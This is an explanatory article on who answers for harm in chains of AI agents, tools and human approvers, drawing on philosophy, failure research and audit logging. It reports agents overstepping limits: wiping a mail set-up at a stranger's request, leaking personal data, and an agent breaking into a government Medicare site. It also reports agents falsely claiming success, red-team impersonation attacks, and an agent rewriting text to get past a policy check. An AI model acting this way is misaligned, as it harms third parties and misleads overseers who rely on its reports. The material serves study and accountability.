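# Assigning responsibility when harm emerges from chains of AI agents and human handoffs

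## Agent chains, human approvers and the kinds of responsibility

An agent chain is a sequence or network of AI agents, software tools and people whose steps together produce one outcome. Companies and public bodies use them to draft insurance claims, write code, book travel and process cases. When a chain causes harm, the people affected want to know who should answer for it and who should pay. Both questions are hard because each participant contributed to the outcome but none decided all of it. Political theorists described this problem in government offices in 1980, and philosophers of computing took it up in the 1990s.

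### The parts of a chain

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. There is no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most definitions include some independent planning and action towards a goal that a user sets. The agents discussed here use a language model to choose the next step. A tool is software that the agent calls to do something outside the model, such as searching a database or sending a payment. An agent's tools and the permissions on them determine what it can do. For example, an agent with read-only access to a register can misread the register but cannot alter it.

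An orchestrating agent divides a task, delegates the parts to other agents and combines their results. IMDA calls it a supervisor and describes two other common layouts. In one, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In the other, a "swarm", agents work at the same time and pass work among themselves. A handoff is any point at which one participant passes a task, data or a draft decision to the next. Agents and tools are hard to distinguish in practice, because an orchestrating agent can call another agent the same way it calls a tool, and the result may be a stored fact or another model's guess.

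An approver is a person who must consent before the system carries out a proposed action. Some chains need consent for every action, some only for critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set amount, and some for none. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Once a business had set them up, six of the 30 could start on a trigger such as an incoming email and finish with no person involved.

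### The companies behind it

A chain usually involves four kinds of organisation. A model provider trains the language model. Component vendors sell parts such as a risk score or a connection to a register. An integrator assembles the parts into a working system, and a deployer uses that system under its own authority. "Provider" can also mean anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it, so a chain can have several providers.

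One company may fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. But Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so most sellers of agents build on a model that another company trained. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs on OpenAI models, and the business customer fills in the templates and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the customer. The customer cannot inspect the model, and the platform cannot foresee every way the agent will be used.

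### The benefits case

An invented case shows how these parts can combine to do harm. A city's benefits office runs a fraud check on a family, with the following steps:

1. A records agent wrongly merges two people's files.
2. A register tool returns an outdated address.
3. A vendor's scoring system uses both results and produces a fraud score above the cutoff. Either error alone would have lifted the score above it.
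4. The orchestrating agent drafts a suspension of the benefit. In its summary it drops a low-confidence warning that would have made the caseworker refuse.
5. The caseworker reads the summary and approves the suspension in 40 seconds.
6. A payment tool stops the benefit.

The landlord then evicts the family, which loses €12,000. The city is the deployer and the caseworker is the approver. An integrator built the chain using a model provider's language model and the vendor's score.

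### Five meanings of "responsible"

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least five things, and the answer can depend on which is meant, even in a small accident. Suppose a plumber skips a pressure test, a joint fails, and water ruins the flat below.

| Term | Meaning | In the plumbing accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring the outcome about | The weak joint let the water out. |
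| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise for the outcome | The plumber suspected the joint and went home early. |
| Legal responsibility | Answering in law for a duty or its breach | Building rules require the test, so an inspector can fine the firm. |
| Accountability | The duty to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | The firm's owner must explain the flood to a licensing board, which can withdraw the licence. |
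| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm | The firm must pay for the neighbour's floor, though its owner never touched the pipe. |

People often confuse these kinds of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes the habit of treating responsibility as only liability, which leaves out the duty to explain. Some legal writing also uses liability broadly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) defines it as legal responsibility for one's actions. The narrower sense in the table is more useful for chains, because a regulator can fine a company without the victim receiving anything.

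The definition of accountability follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a "forum" that can question the actor, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw four questions from Bovens's account: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. "To whom" is easy to overlook. In the benefits case, the caseworker answers to a manager and the integrator may owe the city an explanation under its contract, but neither necessarily owes the family an explanation.

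The payment tool is only a cause of the family's loss, since it makes no sense to blame it or demand money from it. The caseworker is also a cause, and may deserve some blame for approving in 40 seconds. But the caseworker could also be a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what that person caused and chose. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the whole organisation.

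*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) holds a person morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test for causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. In the benefits case, this test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither error caused the outcome, because the merged files or the outdated address alone would have pushed the score over the cutoff.

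To fix this, Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This test comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and it makes both errors causes. It also rules out the familiar office excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible.

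Causing a harm only makes a person a candidate for blame. How much blame they deserve depends on the other half of the test, on which Thompson is fairly strict. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, and an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. In the benefits case, this means that people who never saw the family's file can be blamed, such as whoever decided that caseworkers would approve suspensions from a summary.

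Even so, Thompson thinks the harm from a bank collapse or an oil spill still looks larger than the sum of the faults of everyone involved. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design in future, so that failing to fix a known defect becomes their own fault. Braham and van Hees (2009) doubt that the shortfall is this deep. They argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that claims of an "in principle" gap in individual responsibility are too quick and arise mainly from their proponents' method. The benefits case gives this objection some support, because an investigator with full records could say what each participant did wrong, but that would not settle whether those small wrongs add up to a harm as large as an eviction.

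AI agents add another layer of contributors to the people already involved. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an orchestrating agent has nominal authority but little access to the other agents' reasoning, while those agents control the work without the wider context. The orchestrating agent also can't take the blame as a department head could at the top of an office's chain of command. The person who set the task is a poor substitute, because it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect a user to audit an agent several delegations away, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). Records may not help either. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that contains one agent's call to an outside service but no trace of the agent that had delegated the task.

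EU administrative law also has a many-hands problem in composite procedures, where national and EU authorities each handle a stage of one decision. These procedures resemble agent chains because later participants act on findings or drafts that others produced, so an early mistake can end up in a final decision issued by another body.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. She later co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which examines how those barriers apply to machine learning.

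The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which arises at several levels. No single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Cooper and colleagues observe that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because developers build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands.

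The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard for which nobody is accountable. In 1996 this could look like an evasion. It is more plausible now, because a statistical system will make some errors no matter how carefully its developers work. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected the misdiagnoses. The fraud-score vendor could truthfully say the same about the family, but that would not establish who chose the cutoff or who decided that a score above it should lead to a suspension.

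The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products cause. Some vendors make this worse by invoking trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out. A family trying to find out why its score was so high could run into all four barriers.

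### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands can arise without any machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which can arise with one machine and one operator. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave and hands control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine works as specified, the operator is responsible for the consequences; otherwise, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns in use breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory.

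One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do that day. Such a system learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works and cannot all count as defects. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible for actions of this kind, and that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

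Later writers disagree about this. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys positions ranging from fatalism to proposals that people take vicarious responsibility for machines. It also offers a proof that accountability is impossible under formally specified conditions, but the proof applies only to chains that meet those conditions. By contrast, Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to the word "autonomous", which they think lets people deflect blame. When an agent deletes a company's live systems, they argue, humans have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

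Much of the disagreement is about what a person must have been able to foresee. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer could have predicted the machine's specific behaviour, though he allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. Thompson asks only whether mistakes of that kind were probable. By Matthias's standard, the integrator in the benefits case can say that nobody could have known that this summary would omit this warning. That defence is weak by Thompson's standard, because an integrator that uses software to condense case files for a hurried approver should expect it to leave out something important sooner or later.

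## How harm arises when each step looks acceptable

Each step in the benefits case looks acceptable on its own, yet the family was evicted. The vendor's system calculated the score correctly from the data it received. The orchestrating agent wrote a short summary because caseworkers need short summaries. The caseworker approved a suspension that the summary supported.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, writes that attacks on agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of them harmful alone. Interactions between components can also cause accidents even when every component works as designed, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), so testing each component separately is not enough.

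Much of the research on how groups of agents fail builds on a classification that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 1,642 traces (records of single runs) from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure. The types fall into three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches these categories to the instructions each agent in a chain receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for deciding that the work is finished. People choose all three, so an investigator can examine those choices as well as the agent that made the visible mistake.

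A language model labelled the traces, which is a weakness. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that language models judging the same run can disagree about exactly why it failed.

### Information lost at a handoff

An agent often hands over a shortened version of its work. The next participant sees only that version and can't tell what is missing. Doubts are especially easy to lose, because a summary still makes sense without them. The low-confidence warning in the benefits case disappeared this way.

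*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents that estimated a probability. The early agents passed on thin evidence, the later ones did not check whether it had any substance, and the chain produced a confident figure. In another run, agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they do not show how common the problem is.

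### An early error treated as fact

Some errors start when an agent lacks a piece of information, guesses it, and passes it on without marking it as a guess. The next agent builds on it, and eventually several results depend on the guess and appear to support it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 traces and found agents guessing how a database was organised instead of checking, and replacing missing items with plausible alternatives.

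Other agents could catch such errors but often don't. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran groups of agents on 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics. The agents answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, the researchers analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels largely agreed with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 runs.

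Failures to correct an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed runs, and problems with how the group reached agreement appeared in 83.4%. The first figure is expected to be high, because a group that ends up wrong has almost by definition failed to correct something. The comparison with 500 successful runs is more useful, since the labelling model was not given the outcome of each run. Even among the successful runs, 91.2% contained at least one error.

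| Type of error | Successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning and misused evidence were about equally common in both groups, and the big differences were in what happened afterwards. Problems with agreement became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Once a group of agents had agreed too early, it was about 1.6 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a later correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result.

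Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference, because larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minority answers more often. An integrator that adds agents as a safety measure may therefore gain little.

These results may not carry over fully to a chain like the one in the benefits case. Pitre and colleagues had all the agents work on the same question, whereas agents that each do a different part of a task have fewer chances to notice one another's errors. They also used open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 may be better at correcting mistakes.

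### Unclear authority

An agent may receive text from its owner, from strangers and from documents it opens. A language model processes all of this as one stream, so it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information, or an owner from a stranger. It may obey someone who has no right to instruct it. It may also treat a routine instruction as permission to do anything that would help complete the task.

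In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when strangers can talk to an agent. They set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and send email, and each had an owner with administrative control over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The aim was to find out which failures are possible, so the paper's eleven case studies do not give failure rates.

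In one case, a researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to keep a made-up password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails because its set-up was incomplete. When the researcher kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked the researcher to confirm, and wiped its local mail set-up. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

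The agent asked for approval, but it asked the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers who let the agent run any command, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. In their defence, the researcher could say that the agent came up with the reset, the owner could say that the agent should have checked with them first, and the developers could say that the owner chose the permissions.

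In another case, an agent managed the mailbox of a fictional owner. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the emails. The agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number, but when the stranger asked for the emails, it sent them in full, including the number. The emails also contained a personal secret about a third person, who had no say in how the agent worked. The stranger made the request, the agent's creators had not built in adequate safeguards, and the owner had trusted the agent with the mailbox.

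Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility under current designs is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". That seems too strong for these two cases. The records show who asked for what, and Thompson's foreseeability test would count against whoever gave the agents such broad permissions. It is harder to say how much blame each person deserves.

### Checks left to someone else

A chain can contain several checks and still let an error through if each participant relies on the others. In the benefits case, the vendor may expect the city to check the data, and the integrator may expect the caseworker to catch a bad summary. The caseworker may assume that someone has already reviewed a score above the cutoff, and people tend to over-rely on such systems anyway. *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so these assumptions may go uncorrected. Agents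 can also report success when they have failed, as the one with the secret password did.

Two checks are also worth little more than one if they depend on the same assumption. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the account that had supposedly been stolen, then took each other's agreement as further proof. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have reassured them both.

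Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same errors. Pitre and colleagues found that groups of agents using a single model had fewer communication problems than mixed groups but failed more often to correct errors. Few model families are in commercial use, so a city that buys an agent from one vendor and a checking agent from another could end up with two agents that run on the same model.

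### Agents that set one another off

Agents can also prolong an exchange for days, even when each message is a reasonable reply to the one before. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and one of them set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

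The cost was small, but the same pattern could do more damage if the agents were placing orders or changing records. Neither agent had been told to stop, and neither did anything wrong in any single message. The researcher who started the exchange is an obvious candidate for blame, though the owner paid for it and could have set a limit.

It can also be hard to tell whether agents are keeping a conversation going on their own. The experiment followed an incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prolong the exchange.

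Agents can also spread a problem to one another. One agent in the study had adopted rules from a document that an outsider could edit. Without being told to, it then shared the link with a second agent, which gave the outsider a way to influence both.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and it turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access was unauthorised and happened during internal training and evaluation.

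The government learned of the breach almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, mostly from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who was involved | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The OpenAI agent | It broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. |
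| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It recorded the incident internally after reviewing past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI's security team | It emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | It found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
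| 15 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | It confirmed that the site had a security flaw. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | They learned of the incident. |

The break-in was plainly unacceptable, but many of the later steps looked routine. OpenAI investigated before notifying anyone, then emailed an address meant for security reports. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and tested the claim before raising the alarm. Together these steps kept the news from the prime minister's office for about three months. OpenAI took about twelve weeks to send the email, and the government took another nine days to pass the news up.

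OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the access was unauthorised and that OpenAI should have told the government sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier.

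Exactly what the agent saw is less certain. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, but that the company's review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. When Albanese announced the breach, he said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

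Responsibility is easier to assign for the break-in than in the benefits case because one company built the agent, removed or left out the usual safeguards, and ran it. The security flaw in the government's website was also a cause, but that did not make it acceptable to exploit the flaw.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat of the incident, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The prime minister's department also examined the government's own part. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers AI companies' reporting obligations and how agencies share information, the two points at which the warning was delayed.

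## Reconstructing who did what

OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by reviewing its records of past agent runs. An investigator can reconstruct a chain only from what its participants recorded at the time, and many agent systems don't record details that investigators later need.

### What to record

Six kinds of information are needed to reconstruct a chain. In the benefits case, each would answer a different question.

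| Information | What it would show in the benefits case |
| --- | --- |
| The identity of each agent, tool and person | Which agent merged the two people's files |
| The authority delegated at each handoff | Whether the orchestrating agent had permission to draft a suspension |
| The inputs and outputs at each handoff | That the low-confidence warning reached the orchestrating agent but not the caseworker |
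| The version of each component | Whether the vendor had recently changed its scoring system |
| What the approver saw | The summary exactly as it appeared on the caseworker's screen |
| The action taken | When the payment tool stopped the benefit, and for whom |

Some logs contain enough to replay a decision but not to judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a fraud check that scores a transaction at 0.72 and lets it through because only scores of 0.75 or more go to review. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, the score alone does not show whether the model or the threshold was wrong. The investigator also needs the threshold and the reasons for setting it there.

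Logs also need to include failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent was working around the check.

One missing field can also make a group of rules impossible to check. For example, a company may require approval before an agent uses a certain tool. If its log has no field for approvals, an investigator can't tell whether anyone followed the rule, no matter how many events the log contains.

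Someone could alter a log after the events it records. The weakest logs have no protection against this, and slightly better ones let people add entries but not change them. A stronger method uses hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the code changes if the data does. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so editing an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. The strongest logs also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can check without trusting the company that kept the log.

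### Attribution completeness and depth

In the benefits case, the payment tool acted last. If the log listed only that tool, the family could find out which program stopped their money, but not who instructed it to.

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how well a record avoids this problem. Both use the chain from the participant that carried out each action back to the person or organisation that started the task.

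- **Attribution completeness** is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an investigator can recover.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of participants recovered per action, counting back from the one that acted and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose that the city's own systems keep good records, but the register and the vendor log only their own part.

| Action | Full chain | Participants recovered |
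| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging the files | Records agent, orchestrating agent, city | 3 of 3 |
| Returning the outdated address | Register tool, orchestrating agent, city | 1 of 3 |
| Producing the fraud score | Scoring system, orchestrating agent, city | 1 of 3 |
| Drafting the suspension | Orchestrating agent, city | 2 of 2 |
| Approving the suspension | Caseworker, city | 2 of 2 |
| Stopping the benefit | Payment tool, orchestrating agent, city | 3 of 3 |

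Four of the six actions have a full chain, so attribution completeness is 4/6, or 0.67. The investigator recovers 12 participants across the six actions, which gives a depth of 2, compared with 2.67 for a perfect record. If the log recorded only the last participant for each action, completeness would be 0 and depth would be 1.

Completeness is measured against every relevant action that took place, including any missing from the log. A seventh action with no log entry would lower the figure to 4/7, or 0.57. Calculating completeness therefore requires knowing what the chain did from some source besides the log.

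Both measures also weight all actions equally. Here a score of 0.67 does not show that the two broken chains lead to the outdated address and the fraud score, which the family would probably most want to trace. Even a perfect score would not reveal the missing warning, because the measures cover who acted for whom and not what they passed on.

### Tests of logging and recovery

*Auditable Agents* reports three sets of tests, all using software the researchers built themselves. In the first, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepted input from the language model without checking it. These are security flaws rather than gaps in logging, but a record of what a tool did is less trustworthy if an attacker could have manipulated the tool.

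The researchers also tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to go without signed logs. Aegis records the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of agents that delegated the task to it.

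In the last set of tests, the researchers examined what investigators can recover when only the final text survives. They had each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, then used the patterns to work out which agent had written what. In groups of four to six agents, this correctly identified the source of 82% to 87% of the tokens. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, accuracy was only 22% to 24%, though the other methods reached 4% at most. The technique only works if someone sets it up before the agents run.

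The researchers did not audit any deployed system from start to finish, so their results don't show how high attribution completeness is in practice.

### Signed delegation records

The family or a court may not trust records that the city or a vendor keeps about itself. Digital signatures can help. A signer marks a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since it was signed.

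In a signed delegation record, whoever hands over a task signs a statement of what the recipient may do. If everyone in a chain does this, an investigator can follow the signatures from the last action back to the person who started the task.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose a way to link records that different organisations hold. The records answer four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised this exact action, what the agent did, and whether the system enforced its rules. For the suspension in the benefits case, it would work roughly like this:

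1. Software writes out the action in a fixed format, such as "stop benefit, case 4821", and computes its hash.
2. The caseworker approves the action, and their device signs a record that includes the hash.
3. The payment tool stops the benefit.
4. Every other record about the action includes the same hash, so an investigator can match them up.
5. The investigator recomputes the hash and checks each signature separately.

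If someone later changes the case number, the hashes no longer match. The checking software must also reject a backdated approval, or one person's signature counted twice where two people had to agree.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a specific action, but anyone relying on the record still has to decide whether to trust that person. It also doesn't show that the approval was good enough. The caseworker's signature would prove that they had approved the suspension, but not that they had seen the warning.

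A company can also sign false records about itself. Mih and colleagues therefore describe a stronger option, in which the company registers each record, or just its hash, with an outside service. The service issues a receipt that lets others check that the record existed and what it contained at the time, but not whether it was true.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. So far, the draft only includes rules for recording a person's authorisation. The sections on the agent's permission, its actions and the system's enforcement are placeholders. An agent's authority to delegate to another agent would presumably fall under permission, so the draft does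 not yet specify how to record it.

### Automatic fault-finding

A full log can run to hundreds of steps and take a long time to read. Researchers have tried to automate this by giving the log of a failed run to a language model and asking it which agent made the critical mistake and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for this. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled, each for a single question, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand. The agents were trying to answer practical questions that required work such as web searches.

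Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the Magentic-One logs, which are longer, the best result for the step was 8.8%.

Results have improved a lot since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the log into a map of which steps relied on which, then search backwards from the failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how each error spreads and also look for agents stuck in loops. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) use handoffs and repeated details to select the steps that fed into the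 final answer, and mainly show the model those steps.

| Method | Language model | Given the correct answer? | Right agent | Right step | Right step, Magentic-One only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bakish and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | No | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 69% | 45% | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 70% | 46% | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66% | 47% | 29% |

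The overall figures in the first two rows are averages of the results on the two groups of logs, weighted by the number of logs in each. The best overall results of 2026 are therefore about 70% for identifying the agent and 47% for identifying the step. Some methods do better on one group. Liao and colleagues named the right agent in 74% of the Magentic-One logs, and Bakish and colleagues found the right step in 55% of the logs in the other group.

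How the log is organised can matter as much as the model that reads it. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding information. On the algorithm-assembled systems, the grouping raised the share of steps that Claude Sonnet 4 identified correctly from 21% to 48%. Claude Opus 5 improved only from 46% to 49%, perhaps because it could already infer the structure without the grouping.

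Long runs are harder to trace. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The method found the exact step in at most 24% of them and came within five steps in 36%.

Very high scores for finding the faulty step usually come from tests on errors that researchers planted. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to find the faulty step from the words and word fragments in each record. It was right 91% of the time on Who&When Pro, a set of 6,257 runs with planted errors, but only 27% on TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally. A different method, in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also scored 91% on Who&When Pro, but 36% and 27% on two of the systems in TraceElephant. Planted errors may be easier to recognise from their wording.

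TraceElephant also helps gauge the benefit of better logging. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) built it from full records of 220 failed runs of three agent systems. The low scores suggest that finding the critical mistake is hard even with a complete log.

### The decisive step and legal fault

These tests are used to find the earliest decisive error, Zhang and colleagues' term for a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Formally, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

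In the benefits case, which agent is responsible depends on how the definition of a decisive error treats the steps after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Under that rule, the decisive error is the records agent's merging of the files, because correcting it also removes the later mistakes. Jin and colleagues' test instead reruns the system from the corrected step. The outdated address would then still push the score over the cutoff, so correcting the merged files would not save the family. The earliest correction that would save them is restoring the warning in the summary, which makes the orchestrating agent responsible.

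Neither answer settles who is legally at fault, which usually depends on what someone had a duty to do and whether they took reasonable care. A step can be decisive even though nobody was careless. Careless behaviour may also never show up as a step. For example, the integrator decided before the run started to have caseworkers approve suspensions from a summary.

These methods also limit who or what can be identified as the source of a failure. Jin and colleagues consider only the actions of language models, so they exclude the caseworker. Luo and colleagues treat a tool's output as part of the step in which an agent called the tool, so they would attribute the outdated address to the orchestrating agent's step. Choosing the earliest mistake is also only a convention. A court can hold several parties at fault for the same harm, and dividing responsibility among them requires other methods.

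The answers counted as correct in these tests are partly opinion. The experts who labelled Who&When judged whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the systems, and Liao and colleagues have a language model make the same kind of judgement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the experts' disagreements as a sign that some failures have more than one reasonable explanation.

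Automatic fault-finding is still useful for deciding where to look first. On the algorithm-assembled systems, Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled mistake 84% of the time. But a method that picks the wrong step more than half the time provides only weak evidence that a particular person or agent was at fault.

### Gaps in the evidence

When a chain spans several companies, often none of them has the whole record. The city might hold the caseworker's approval, the vendor the calculation behind the score, and the model provider the exact version of the model. One company's records may not match another's, and each has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes unless a contract or the law makes it disclose them. Signatures don't solve this, and Mih and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't deal with a participant that refuses to keep records.

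Investigators also can't make up for poor records later. *Auditable Agents* points out that investigators can sometimes infer who wrote a piece of text, but they can't recover a detail that nobody recorded and left no other trace. Signing an old log protects it only from later changes, and someone may have altered it before it was signed.

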